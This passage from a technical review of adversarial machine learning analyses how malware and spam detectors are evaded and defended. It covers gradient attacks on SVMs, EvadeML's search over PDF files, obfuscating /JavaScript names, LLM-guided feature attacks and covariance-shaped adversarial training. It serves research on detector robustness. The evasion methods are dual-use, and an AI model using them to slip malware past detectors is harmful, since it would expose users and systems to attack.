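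Four of the defences add a second model to detect tampering. σ-binary evaded each of them more than 90% of the time with fewer than ten feature changes, and every time with up to twenty. Two defences based on adversarial training resisted small numbers of changes better, but σ-binary evaded them 99.5% and 96.6% of the time when it could change any number of features.

PAD-SMA had kept its accuracy above 83.45% in an earlier evaluation against fifteen attacks with no limit on the number of changes. σ-binary evaded it 36.3% of the time with fewer than ten changes, 89.8% with up to fifty and 94.6% with no limit. PAD-SMA also took much more computation than the next best defence and made more mistakes on benign apps.

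Jafari and Shameli-Sendi don't name Sec-SVM among their defences, so their numbers don't measure the effect of bounded weights. They also altered only feature vectors and gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. Even so, the results show that a defence can slow an attacker who makes a few changes yet fail almost completely against one who can make many, as code transplantation allows.

An attacker may not need to know the detector's weights either. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (Lan and Nait-Abdesselam, 2025) used two language models to choose which Drebin features to add. The first model adds a feature, the second classifies the resulting list as malicious or benign and generates an explanation, and the first uses that explanation to choose its next change. When the second model labels the list benign, the attacker tries it on the real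 detector. The attack succeeded up to 97% of the time across three detectors and needed three attempts per sample on average. Adversarial training reduced its success rate by more than 30% on average. This attack also produced feature lists rather than finished apps, but it only added features, which is usually safer than removing them.

*More Is Never Less* proposes defending against attacks that add features by making the detector monotone, which means that adding a feature can never lower the malware score. A linear detector is monotone if it has no negative weights, and an engineer could ensure this in Sec-SVM by setting the lower limit on every weight to zero. A transplant then could not lower the score, however many features it added and however closely they were correlated.

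A detector without negative weights can't use evidence that an app is benign. Jorgensen and colleagues had the same problem with a spam filter trained only on spam-like words. *More Is Never Less* aims to make the protection practical by combining monotonicity with multiple-instance learning, which Jorgensen and colleagues used to judge the parts of an email separately. Its evaluation draws on a collection of 224,965 dated apps from Google Play, spanning four years.

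An attacker can still lower an app's score from a monotone detector by removing features. For example, the attacker can encrypt a suspicious web address and decrypt it when the app runs. This lowers the score if the extra code adds less to it than the address did.

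## PDF malware: kernel boundaries and features an attack must keep

Drebin and Sec-SVM give a feature the same weight in every app. An SVM with an RBF kernel can account for combinations of features, for example by classifying a script as harmless in a long form but suspicious in an otherwise blank document. But training data contain only a tiny share of the possible combinations, especially when features are correlated. Ten yes/no features that always have the same value produce only two of 1,024 possible combinations. An attacker who changes one of the ten creates a combination absent from the training data, which the SVM must still classify. Much of the research on this problem uses malicious PDF files.

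### The verdict far from the training data

As a file moves away from every training example, its similarities to them shrink towards zero, so an RBF SVM's score approaches the intercept b. Russu (2017) concludes in *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* that the SVM labels any sufficiently unusual file benign if b is negative and malicious if b is positive.

This default can be arbitrary. Suppose the training set has one malicious file and two benign ones, and the similarity between any two of them is close to zero. A hard-margin SVM must give the malicious file a score of 1 and the benign files −1, and the coefficients of the two classes must have equal totals. The solution is α = 4/3 for the malicious file, α = 2/3 for each benign file, and b = −1/3, so the SVM classifies unusual files as benign. With two malicious files and one benign file, b would be +1/3 and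 it would classify unusual files as malicious.

In the first case, with yes/no features and γ = 0.1, changing 14 features of the malicious file lowers its score to (4/3)exp(−1.4) − 1/3, just below zero. The altered file does not have to resemble either of the benign ones. In the second case, the attacker has to come within 13 features of the benign file, because moving away from the malicious files achieves nothing.

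A linear SVM has no such default, because its score keeps rising or falling along w however far a file is from the data. It therefore labels everything on one side of its boundary benign, including regions that contain no benign files.

### Empty regions and mimicry

An attacker can therefore evade a detector by entering a region that the detector labels benign despite having no training data there, or by copying the features of benign files, which is called mimicry. Russu attributes the first kind of evasion to a weakness in the learning algorithm, and successful mimicry to a weakness in the features.

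Retraining can fix the first weakness. In the example above, adding the altered file to the training set as malicious raises b from −0.33 to −0.11. A more heavily altered file still evades detection, but adding that one too makes b positive, so the classifier now labels the empty region malicious. No benign file is nearby, so this correction need not cause false alarms on files like those in the training set.

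Retraining fails against complete mimicry because no classifier can separate files with identical features, so the detector needs different features. Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware*, found this problem in a detector they built for Flash files, a web multimedia format. They explain that retraining on the attacks could be ineffective because the attacks' feature vectors had become indistinguishable from those of benign files.

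### Gradient attacks on PDF detectors

A PDF file is a hierarchy of linked objects, such as pages, images and scripts, with keywords like /JavaScript that identify them. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors that count how often each keyword occurs. They used about 100 keywords and capped each count at 100. Their data were 500 malicious files from Contagio, a public archive, and 500 benign files from the web. In each of five random splits, they trained the detectors on half the files and tested them on the other half.

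Removing an object can corrupt a PDF, but the format lets anyone append a new version with extra objects. The simulated attacker could therefore only add keywords, up to 50 in total. The attack uses the gradient of the classifier's score to find the changes that lower it fastest. For a linear SVM, the gradient is the weight vector w everywhere, so the attacker adds the same keyword until its count reaches the cap, then moves on to the next best. The attacker usually started with /Linearized, which marks a file arranged for fast viewing on the web.

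For an RBF SVM, the direction of steepest descent depends on where the file is:

2γ Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ k(xᵢ, x)(x − xᵢ)

Each malicious training example pushes the file away and each benign one pulls it closer, in proportion to its similarity to the file. These forces fade with distance, so an attack can stall in a region far from any training examples, where the score is nearly flat but still positive.

To avoid this, Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulls the attack towards benign files. The attacker then minimises

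g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

where g is the detector's score, the sum covers n benign files known to the attacker, and h sets how far the pull of each one extends. The sum is larger where benign files are dense, and λ sets its importance. They illustrated the effect with a linear SVM that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. With λ = 0, the altered 3 barely resembled a 7, but the SVM misclassified it anyway. With λ = 10, it looked like a mixture of the two digits.

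With a threshold that flagged 0.5% of benign PDF files, adding 5 to 10 keywords to a malicious file was enough to evade the linear SVM almost every time, whatever the value of C. The RBF SVM's detection rate also fell as the attacker added keywords, but more slowly. An attacker who had only 100 files and the detector's verdicts on them could train a substitute detector and do almost as well as one who knew the real detector exactly.

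The density term made attacks on the linear SVM less successful because it diverted them from the most direct route. Against an RBF SVM with γ = 1, it made attacks with full knowledge significantly more successful. In a 2014 chapter on the same experiments, Biggio and colleagues add that the term gave no significant improvement when the attacker had to use a substitute classifier. They also warn that it can steer an attack away from empty regions where evasion would have worked.

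Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade than either SVM. Their scores were so flat far from the boundary that the attack often could not start, but it succeeded much more often with the density term. So a detector can look secure because one search method gets stuck. The attacks changed keyword counts. Biggio and colleagues consider it straightforward to turn these counts back into files, but acknowledge that adding content may also change other, correlated features.

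### Enclosing the benign class

If the region labelled benign fits closely around the benign training files, the attacker has to mimic those files. That may be impossible for a file that must contain a working exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw in the PDF reader. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* explores ways to get this close fit without adding to the computation needed for training.

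The choice of kernel affects how much an attacker's changes reduce a file's similarity to the original. The Laplacian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖₁), sums the absolute differences between feature values, while the RBF kernel sums the squared differences. If γ is 0.01 and the attacker raises one keyword count by 10, the altered file's similarity to the original is 0.90 under the Laplacian kernel and 0.37 under the RBF kernel. If the attacker instead changes 100 features by 0.1 each, the similarities are 0.90 and 0.99. Russu therefore recommends the Laplacian kernel against a few large changes and the RBF kernel against many small ones. With yes/no features the choice makes no difference, because each difference is 0 or 1 and squaring doesn't change it.

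Russu's argument rests on a bound for the Laplacian kernel: a change of total size d can remove at most a fraction 1 − exp(−γd) of the score that comes from malicious training examples. He states a similar bound for the RBF kernel, using squared distance, but it can fail. If γ = 1 and a file moves from distance 1 to distance 2 from a malicious example, that example's contribution falls by 95%, while the bound allows only 63%. Neither bound accounts for what an attacker gains by moving closer to benign examples, so they are more useful for analyzing attacks that move into empty regions than for analyzing mimicry.

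Another adjustment is to use a smaller γ, which widens the kernel so that the score changes more slowly with distance. In the three-file example, halving γ to 0.05 would raise the number of changes needed from 14 to 28 if the training files still had almost no similarity. Russu also suggests using a smaller γ for malicious examples only. This makes the kernel asymmetric, so ordinary SVM training may not converge, but an engineer can instead use the similarities as input features for a linear SVM.

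The last adjustment is to give errors on malicious and benign files different values of C, the constant that limits each αᵢ. Under Russu's bound, a lower C for malicious files should help because smaller coefficients leave less score to lose, but it also lowers the score a malicious file starts with. In the three-file example, limiting the malicious file's coefficient to 1 moves b to −1/2, and the attacker needs 7 changes instead of 14.

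Lowering C for the benign files works better in this example. If their coefficients can't exceed 0.4, b rises to +0.2, and the SVM labels empty regions malicious while still classifying all three training files correctly. But it also flags any new harmless file that differs from both benign training files in seven or more features. Russu acknowledges that the best values of C depend on the data and may change considerably if an engineer later adjusts b to reach a chosen false positive rate.

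*Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* reports that unequal costs and changes to kernel parameters can improve security. But in Russu's tests of linear SVMs on handwritten digits and spam, unequal costs helped only slightly when he held false positives at 1%. Enclosure protects the detector by treating unfamiliar files as suspicious, so a strict limit on false positives leaves it able to provide little protection.

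Russu also describes a more direct way to defend classifiers without a usable gradient. It combines a random forest trained on both classes with a one-class SVM trained only on benign files. A second one-class SVM then classifies each file using both outputs. This can detect malware that the forest misclassifies as benign but that still looks unlike any benign file.

### A search through working files

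These methods protect the detector by limiting where benign files can lie. Tong, Li and colleagues instead worked out which features a malicious file can't lose, in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017). They tested their defence mainly with EvadeML, an attack that Xu, Qi and Evans published in 2016. EvadeML alters real PDF files and checks that they still do harm.

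EvadeML uses genetic programming, a search that repeatedly makes random changes and keeps the most promising results. It starts with a malicious PDF and creates 48 variants by deleting objects, inserting objects from benign files, or swapping objects. The detector scores each variant, and a sandbox, an isolated computer for running files safely, shows whether the variant still behaves maliciously. The search changes the best variants again, for up to 20 generations. The attacker needs to know the detector's scores but not its features or weights.

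Tong and colleagues attacked four detectors, all SVMs with RBF kernels. Two structure-based detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, use features that record whether a file contains particular paths through its object hierarchy, such as /OpenAction/JS, which leads to a script that runs when the file opens. Hidost merges paths with similar meanings, much as Li and Vorobeychik merged synonyms. The other two are versions of PDFRate, a content-based detector that uses keyword counts and properties such as file size. One version has real-valued features, and the other records only whether each value is zero.

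They trained on about 10,000 files from Contagio and measured robustness as the share of 100 malicious test files for which EvadeML found no evasive variant. SL2013 scored 16% and Hidost only 2%, so merging similar paths had not made Hidost safer. The real-valued PDFRate also scored only 2%, but the yes/no version scored 100% without retraining.

Tong and colleagues call this last result a great surprise. Part of the reason for it may be that yes/no features limit how far an attacker can move a file from the training data. Two files can differ in at most 135 of PDFRate's features, so with the study's γ of 0.01, no similarity can fall below exp(−1.35), or 0.26. In the real-valued version, one extreme count can reduce every similarity almost to zero. But this can't fully explain the difference, because similarities in Hidost can't fall below 0.09, yet EvadeML evaded it almost every time.

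### How to find conserved features

Tong and colleagues call a yes/no feature conserved if changing it alone would stop the file from being malicious. To find such features, they delete the objects of a malicious PDF one path at a time and run each resulting file in the sandbox. They rule out any path whose deletion doesn't stop the malicious behaviour, then replace the objects on the remaining paths with objects from a benign file and test again. A path is conserved for that file only if replacement also stops the malicious behaviour.

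Deleting an object can also remove paths that run through it, so the procedure records which features depend on which. It then combines the results from many files, because different exploits need different objects. It drops a feature and its dependents if at least three times as many files can do without the feature as need it. A path that 10 files need and 29 do not therefore stays on the list, so a "conserved" feature can be one that most of the malicious files do not need.

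The procedure found 8 conserved features out of 6,087 in SL2013, 7 out of 961 in Hidost, and 4 out of 135 in the version of PDFRate with yes/no features. Most of the paths involve scripts, but the lists also include /Pages, and the file may not work without it.

Ordinary feature selection wouldn't have identified the conserved features. When Tong and colleagues used an L1 penalty to reduce SL2013 to eight features, only three were conserved, and the selection had to grow to 510 features before it included all eight conserved ones. A feature can predict malware well merely because attackers were careless. For example, many leave out the author's name, but they can easily add one.

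A detector that used only SL2013's eight conserved features resisted EvadeML completely. But at a 4% false positive rate, it missed 11% of ordinary malware, which makes it impractical on its own.

### Training with some features fixed

Tong and colleagues used the retraining loop of Li and Vorobeychik. Each simulated attacker starts with a malicious vector x_M and minimises

f(x) + λ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x_M,ᵢ)²

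where f is the classifier's score and the second term penalises changes. The new defence adds one condition: xᵢ = x_M,ᵢ for every conserved feature i.

An example with two features shows why this might help. Suppose malicious files typically contain a script and no author, while benign files contain an author and no script. An unrestricted attacker deletes the script and adds an author. Retraining then labels the resulting feature vector malicious, although it describes an ordinary benign file, not a working attack. If the script has to stay, the attacker can only add an author, and the classifier learns that a file with both a script and an author can also be malicious.

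The table shows robustness against EvadeML. For comparison, Tong and colleagues also retrained the detectors on files that EvadeML itself had produced.

| Detector | Original | Retrained on EvadeML files | Retrained on altered vectors | Same, with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, real-valued | 2% | 96% | 100% | Not defined |
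| PDFRate, yes/no | 100% | Not needed | 100% | 100% |

Many files could still evade the structure-based detectors after unrestricted retraining, and fixing seven or eight features removed most or all of this weakness. The content-based detectors resisted EvadeML without fixed features, but fixing them made the yes/no version of PDFRate more accurate on ordinary files than unrestricted retraining did, particularly at low false positive rates. SL2013 and Hidost also lost less accuracy when the features were fixed.

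Retraining on EvadeML's files did best on SL2013, but the protection often failed against other attacks. MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add, succeeded every time against most of the detectors hardened with EvadeML and never against those trained with conserved features fixed. Tong and colleagues applied MalGAN to feature vectors, reasoning that the matching objects are easy to add to a file. A stronger version of an earlier mimicry attack evaded the EvadeML-hardened, real-valued PDFRate in most cases, while both versions of PDFRate retrained on altered vectors remained robust. EvadeML explores only some of the ways to alter a file, so a detector trained on its output may learn to recognise those in particular.

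### Attacks that remove the conserved features

An attacker who knows about the defence may try to hide the conserved features. The PDF format allows a name such as /JavaScript to be written as a series of character codes, which PDFRate's feature extractor doesn't decode. Tong and colleagues used this flaw to disguise seven names in each malicious file. In tests with the yes/no version of PDFRate, a detector that relied only on conserved features then caught none of the attacks. The detector retrained with those features held fixed still resisted 98% of them, and the one retrained without that restriction resisted them all.

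This suggests that retraining did more than put weight on the fixed features. The simulated attackers could change all the other features, so the classifier also had to find evidence among those, and the disguised files probably still differed from benign ones in other ways. Tong and colleagues call the result surprising and suggest that conserved features may be only part of the solution. The disguise was also the same for every file and wasn't adjusted based on the detector's scores. Combining it with a search like EvadeML's would be a harder test.

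Another attack, reverse mimicry, inserts a malicious script into a benign PDF. Some of these scripts were on paths that SL2013 and Hidost don't track, so the feature vector lacked the conserved features even though the file contained a script. A substantial share of the files therefore evaded the detectors that use only conserved features. Hidost retrained with conserved features fixed was nearly 20% more robust than the version that uses only those features, but it was still vulnerable, because retraining can't make a detector respond to a path it doesn't track.

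### Conserved features and dependence

The defence fixes the features that sandbox tests show the attack needs. Unlike the covariance-based training that other researchers tested against EvadeML, it never estimates Σ, which describes how features have occurred together. This helps when a correlation exists only because attackers were careless, since the defence doesn't depend on the correlation continuing.

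The procedure for finding conserved features does bring in some dependence between features. Tong and colleagues also tried fixing only the features that mention JavaScript, which an expert might choose by hand. Hidost's robustness was then 53%, compared with 100% for the full list. The shorter list left out /Names, /OpenAction and /Pages, and the first two are parents of the script paths. A simulated attacker who can delete /OpenAction while keeping /OpenAction/JS produces a vector that no real file can have. This may explain the lower result, although on SL2013 the shorter list did better than the full one, at 100% versus 87%.

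The simulated attacker can still separate parents from children or make other impossible combinations among the thousands of features that aren't fixed. The defence therefore works mainly as a substitute for a model of dependence, and a fairly simple one, because it needs only a short list of features instead of all the relations between them.

The definition also considers only one change at a time. Suppose a file runs its script through /OpenAction, and deleting that path makes the file harmless. An attacker might first add another path that starts the same script and then delete the original, just as a spammer replaces "money" with "cash". Neither path is necessary as long as the other is present. A rule covering this case would require at least one working path, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, instead of fixing x₁ and x₂ separately.

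## Windows malware and social-network spam: adversarial training shaped by the covariance

Tong and colleagues fixed a few features of each malicious file during retraining and let the simulated attacker change the rest in any combination. In *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) instead let the attacker change any feature but limited the overall size of the change. Changes that break the correlations in the training data count more toward that limit. They tested this on Windows malware, PDF malware, loan applications and Twitter spam.

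### From a ball to an ellipse

Ordinary adversarial training looks for the network parameters θ that solve

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is the loss and δ is the attacker's change to example xᵢ. The permitted changes form a ball of radius ε around each example. No simple formula gives the worst δ for a neural network, so engineers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). This takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, shrinks δ if it has left the ball, and repeats. The network then trains on the altered examples.

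Erdemir and colleagues replace the ball with the set ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, where Ω is a matrix. In the main version, ΩᵀΩ = Σ⁻¹, so ‖Ωδ‖ is the Mahalanobis length of the change. With two features, the permitted changes form an ellipse.

The spam filter that uses links and length, which have a correlation of 0.9, illustrates the difference. The table gives the largest permitted change when ε = 1.

| Direction of change | Ball | Ellipse |
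|---|---|---|
| Links and length rise together | 1 | 1.38 |
| Length alone | 1 | 0.44 |
| Links alone | 1 | 0.44 |
| Length rises and links fall equally | 1 | 0.32 |

When the covariance is used to measure the size of a change, a change that breaks the usual pattern among features counts as larger than one that follows it. Erdemir and colleagues argue that this makes the training examples more realistic. In their loan data, for example, loan size and duration have a correlation of 0.62, so altering one without the other produces an odd application. Training a network to resist such applications may reduce its accuracy on ordinary ones for no benefit.

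But padding, the spammer's easiest move, now counts as one of the harder changes. For Gaussian classes, *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* already implied that the weights Σ⁻¹μ stay optimal against an attack set with this shape, so the filter still relies on length. If only spam can change, the best response is to move the intercept. With ε = 1, the padding needed to get the average spam email through rises from 1.11 to 1.35, and false alarms rise from 1.1% to 3.6%. An engineer could get the same filter by lowering the threshold, without adversarial training. Neural networks and real data don't fit this model exactly, so the training may help them more.

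The search for δ also uses the covariance less than the formula suggests. Erdemir and colleagues keep the ordinary gradient steps and, when δ leaves the ellipse, shrink it without changing its direction. For a linear filter, the gradient always points along w, so Σ affects only how far δ goes. When ε = 1, this search lowers the score of a filter that uses only links by the equivalent of 0.44 links. The strongest attack in the ellipse lowers it by the equivalent of 1.00 link, because it reduces length as well. A neural network's gradient changes during the search, so δ can change direction, but the method does not direct it towards the strongest attack in the ellipse.

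### Other ways to set the limits

Erdemir and colleagues also tried simpler matrices that limit how much each feature can change and ignore correlations between features. One sets each limit in proportion to the feature's correlation with the label. This would be a serious mistake in the spam example, because length has no correlation with the label and the simulated spammer could never pad a message.

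Another version uses Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its features by their average contribution. This version would let length vary because the filter relies on it.

Masking, the most direct version, allows changes only in features that the expected attack can alter. Erdemir and colleagues knew that the test attacks added bytes to Windows malware files, so they allowed changes only in the counts of byte values, a histogram of byte values and entropy, and information about the file's sections.

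They compared estimating the covariance from all the training data with estimating it from benign examples only. They prefer the second because they think it leads the changes towards the benign class. That explanation is doubtful, because the ellipse is centred on the malicious example and extends equally far in opposite directions, so only the gradient can indicate where the benign examples are. In the spam example, the covariance of all the data is the one that makes movement between the classes easier, because it includes the gap between their averages. It raises the limit on links alone from 0.44 to 1.09.

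### What the experiments found

All the experiments used a four-layer network and standardised features. Erdemir and colleagues altered 90% of the malicious training examples and left the benign ones unchanged. They set ε for each method so that the average Euclidean length of δ was about the same across methods, and repeated this for several average lengths.

The Windows data came from EMBER, the 2018 predecessor of the EMBER2024 benchmark. It has 2,381 features per file, 600,000 labelled training files and 200,000 test files. The attacks were 9,000 working files made with the winning methods from a 2019 evasion competition. Some methods added bytes greedily until a known model's score fell below a threshold. Others added a new section filled with one repeated byte or with text from a Microsoft licence agreement.

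The German Credit loan data covers 1,000 applicants. The Twitter data has 41,354 examples, each described by 31 features, such as the ratio of followers to accounts followed. The table gives the share of altered malicious examples that each network still detected, using the average change that worked best for each method.

| Data | Standard training | Ball | Benign covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 73% | 90.2% | 90.9% |
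| PDF malware | 11.1% | 87.4% | 92.9% |
| German Credit | 60% | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Twitter spam | 17.5% | 89.6% | 92.5% |

Adversarial training produced most of the gain, whether or not the covariance shaped it. On Windows malware, using the covariance added 2.7 percentage points or slightly fewer at three of the smaller budgets. It added only 0.7 points when each method used its best budget, which is about the size of the variation between training runs.

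With the largest training changes, masking detected 95.8% of the altered Windows files, compared with 89.0% for the benign covariance and 88.4% for the ball. Masking had an advantage because it used knowledge of the test attacks, and it might fail against an attack that altered, say, the list of imported functions. Still, knowing what the attacker could change helped far more here than knowing how the features vary together.

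Erdemir and colleagues also tested every defence on the same files, which greedy attacks had produced against other models: a standard network, one adversarially trained network and a decision-tree model. An attacker who searched for weaknesses in each defence separately would probably do better.

The PDF result needs the same caution. Erdemir and colleagues used 110,841 PDF samples with 135 features, along with altered files from EvadeML that came with the dataset. Tong and colleagues ran EvadeML afresh against each retrained detector, which is a harder test, so the 92.9% detection rate here isn't comparable to their figures. Within the experiment, though, using the covariance cut the share of altered files missed from 12.6% to 7.1% and slightly raised accuracy on unaltered files, from 97.6% to 97.8%.

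The German Credit results are weak evidence either way. The networks classified 64% to 70% of unaltered applications correctly, while labeling every applicant a good risk would be right for 70% of the dataset. Only 155 applications were altered, so a difference of 0.4 points is less than one applicant. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) introduced the attack, LowProFool. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) explains that it concentrates its changes on the less important features. Erdemir and colleagues rate limits based on label correlation as the best of the new shapes only at the two largest budgets, which surprised them because LowProFool uses the same correlations. But those limits allow the largest changes to important features, which LowProFool is designed to avoid changing.

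On Twitter spam, the benign covariance's advantage over the ball varied with the training budget. It was ahead by 9.6 points at an average change of 0.3, behind by half a point at 0.7, and ahead by 5.2 points at 1. With each method at its best budget, the covariance was also less accurate on unaltered data, at 89.8% against 91.1% for the ball. Erdemir and colleagues report overall accuracy but no false positive rates, so a network might catch more altered spam partly because it flags more legitimate users. A comparison at a fixed false positive rate would settle this.

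On the Twitter data, covariance-shaped training also did better than ball training against ordinary PGD attacks limited to a ball. Realism is a poor explanation for this result, because ball training should prepare a network for exactly those attacks. The gap was below five points when the attack was no larger than the average training change, but it reached 31 points for a larger attack, with detection of 61.8% compared with 30.5%. The two methods were matched on the average length of δ, so some changes in the ellipse can be much longer than any in the ball, which may explain the gap. When Erdemir and colleagues also imposed the ball's limit on every change, detection fell from 61.8% to 47.9%.

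### Guarantees for sets of different shapes

A certificate proves that no change in a given set alters the classifier's verdict on a given example. Tests against known attacks can't prove this, because a better attack may exist. Erdemir and colleagues adapted two certification methods to the new sets.

One method uses linear programming to bound how far the correct class's score could fall relative to the other class's under any permitted change. The exact problem is hard because the network's units output zero for negative inputs, so the method replaces each unit's possible behaviour with a slightly larger convex region that contains it. A solution to the dual problem then gives a lower bound on the score difference. If the bound is positive, no change in the set can cause a misclassification. When the permitted changes form a ball, the bound includes a penalty of ε‖ν‖, where ν measures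 how strongly the inputs affect the score difference and the norm is the dual of the one that limits δ. For the new sets, the penalty becomes ε‖Ω⁻¹ν‖.

The other method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the majority verdict. If the base classifier gives that verdict with probability p, no change to the input shorter than some radius can overturn it. When the noise has covariance Σ, the radius is a Mahalanobis distance. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) derives a radius that equals Φ⁻¹(p) for two classes, where Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. Erdemir and colleagues use the quantiles of a χ distribution, the distribution of the length of a random Gaussian vector. For 31 features and p = 0.9, their radius is 0.93 and the *ANCER* radius is 1.28. The smaller radius is still valid, but it understates how large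 a change the classifier can withstand.

The table gives the share of Twitter spam that each method certified.

| Method and set | Network trained with the ball | Network trained with benign covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, ball | 34.7% | 43.0% |
| Linear programming, benign covariance | 80.2% | 81.3% |
| Smoothing, same noise in every direction | 51.0% | 61.8% |
| Smoothing, benign-covariance noise | 66.5% | 90.1% |

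Comparing the two networks within a row is fair, and the covariance-trained one did better each time. Comparing the rows is not, because their certificates cover different sets of perturbations, and a certificate for a smaller set may succeed more often just because the set is smaller. In the spam example, the ellipse with ε = 1 has only 44% of the area of the ball with the same ε. More generally, the covariance matrix of standardised features has a determinant of at most 1, so at equal ε the ellipsoid never has the larger volume. Erdemir and colleagues conclude from comparing the rows that certificates with the new shapes are better, but the comparison doesn't establish this.

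Eiras and colleagues propose a stricter comparison, in which one certificate is superior only if its set contains the other's. The ellipse in the spam example would need ε = 3.16 to contain the ball of radius 1. Where neither set contains the other, they compare volumes, though a large volume does little to protect the classifier if it lies in directions the attacker doesn't use.

The figures for label correlation also conflict with the stated scaling. Erdemir and colleagues scale the weights so that their squares sum to 1. No weight can then exceed 1, so the set contains the whole ball of the same ε, and any network that is safe throughout the set is also safe in the ball. Yet at ε = 0.3 they report that the ball-trained network has a defense success rate of 76.8% for the larger set and only 34.7% for the ball. The experiment must have used some other scaling, so we can learn little from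 these rates about which shape is better.

### Is a rare change hard to make?

Erdemir and colleagues support their method with a theorem about consistency. They call an altered example γ-consistent if its probability density is at least γ under a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, and they show that a smaller ε guarantees a higher γ. But the proof evaluates the density at the change δ instead of the altered example x + δ, and it leaves out the mean of the class. The density is therefore highest when δ is zero, so an unaltered file counts as the most consistent even if it looks nothing like a benign one.

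In the spam example, the theorem misleadingly favours the change that does less to make spam resemble legitimate mail. The average spam email is 4.59 Mahalanobis units from the average legitimate one. The longest change the ellipse allows at ε = 1 lowers links and length together, and reduces this distance only to 4.47. Padding by 1.11 reduces it to 2.55, but training with ε = 1 never includes this padding because its own Mahalanobis length, also 2.55, exceeds 1.

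Erdemir and colleagues report that the average squared Mahalanobis length of δ was 1.28 for covariance-shaped changes and 2.1 for changes from the ball, and they take this as evidence that the covariance-shaped changes are more realistic. But the method was designed to limit this length, so the result mostly confirms that it does.

Real attackers may not follow the correlations between features. Izmailov and colleagues' attacks altered low-variance edge pixels. An ellipse based on Σ would allow almost no change to those pixels, so covariance-shaped training would leave a network unprepared for such attacks.

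The method makes more sense when a correlation comes from something the attacker can't avoid. If adding code to a program always changes both its size and its byte counts, examples that change only one are useless for training. The benign covariance may also sometimes mimic the effect of conserved features. If benign PDFs almost never contain a certain script path, its variance among them is close to zero, and the simulated attacker can hardly remove it from a malicious file. This would help if the exploit needs the path, but if the path is only a careless habit of malware authors, training would miss an easy attack.

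Binary features cause more trouble. If a feature is present in 1% of benign files and unrelated to the others, its standard deviation is about 0.1. Switching it on is then a change of about ten standard deviations, which training with a smaller ε never includes. An attacker may be able to make that change with one harmless line of code. *DeepTrust* avoids fractional changes by adapting adversarial training to switch whole features on or off. *Non-Uniform Adversarial Perturbations for Discrete Tabular Datasets* (Nandy and Chauhan, 2023) replaces the covariance with distances between embeddings, which are vectors that a model learns for the values of each feature.

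Estimating Σ is also difficult when there are many features. For EMBER, Σ has about 2.8 million distinct entries, and it cannot be inverted if any feature never varies in the training data. Adding λI makes Σ invertible, but the attacker's limit in a direction with no variation is then ε√λ, which the engineer chooses rather than estimates from the data. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) notes the same obstacles for smoothing with correlated noise and suggests simpler matrices, such as those that allow correlations only within blocks of features. Eiras and colleagues assume a diagonal matrix for efficiency, which drops the correlations.

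Theory offers a way to choose the shape without assuming it should match the data. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024) uses one matrix for the attack and another for the defence, and studies how to divide a fixed training budget among directions when the attack is known. For a linear classifier with weights w, the damage depends on wᵀAw, where A describes the attack. If spammers only pad, this is the squared weight on length, and the defender can reduce it by training against changes in length alone. According to the same paper, defending some directions reduces accuracy. Masking on EMBER followed this principle, and its results fit the theory better than they fit the argument for using Σ.

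### Attacks that keep or break correlations

Later research has mostly used correlations to build better attacks. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each example into a short vector and reconstructs it. The attack alters this vector instead of the features directly, so the reconstructed example should keep the usual relations between features, including nonlinear ones that Σ can't describe.

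*Shapes are not enough* (2026) describes an attack that fools a classifier of particle-physics data while keeping the altered dataset's correlation matrix close to the original. A second version preserves distance correlation, which also detects non-linear dependence, making successful attacks harder to find. Preserving correlations constrains only the dataset as a whole, so it is a looser limit than the one Erdemir and colleagues place on each example. A defender who checks only whether the correlations in incoming data look normal could miss such an attack.

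Other physicists attack the correlations themselves. *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (2025) measures how far its altered data depart from the original correlation matrix, and uses the altered examples as additional training data. This is nearly the reverse of covariance-shaped training, which penalizes changes that break correlations. Attacking the correlations may be more useful for security whenever an attacker can easily break one, as with padding.

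Some recent evaluation tools don't measure correlation. AURORA, which Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) present in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, gives less weight to attacks that change an example too much or break rules about single features, such as a category with two values at once. It measures numerical changes by Euclidean distance, so in the spam example, raising both links and length by 1 would count the same as raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1, although the Mahalanobis lengths of these changes are 1.03 and 4.47. AURORA would therefore not give less weight to an attack merely because the change it makes is rare, but it also can't detect impossible combinations of numerical values.

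No one appears to have independently reproduced the advantage that Erdemir and colleagues reported. According to the software index Ecosyste.ms, their public code covers only the Windows malware experiments. It includes covariance matrices and attack files, so anyone can rerun the Windows test, in which the covariance helped only slightly, but would have to rebuild the PDF and Twitter experiments. Adversarial training in general has had more attention. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, counts 18 studies that use it or a variant to defend models of tabular data, but finds that researchers have tested few attacks against such defences.

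## Network traffic: dependencies written as constraints

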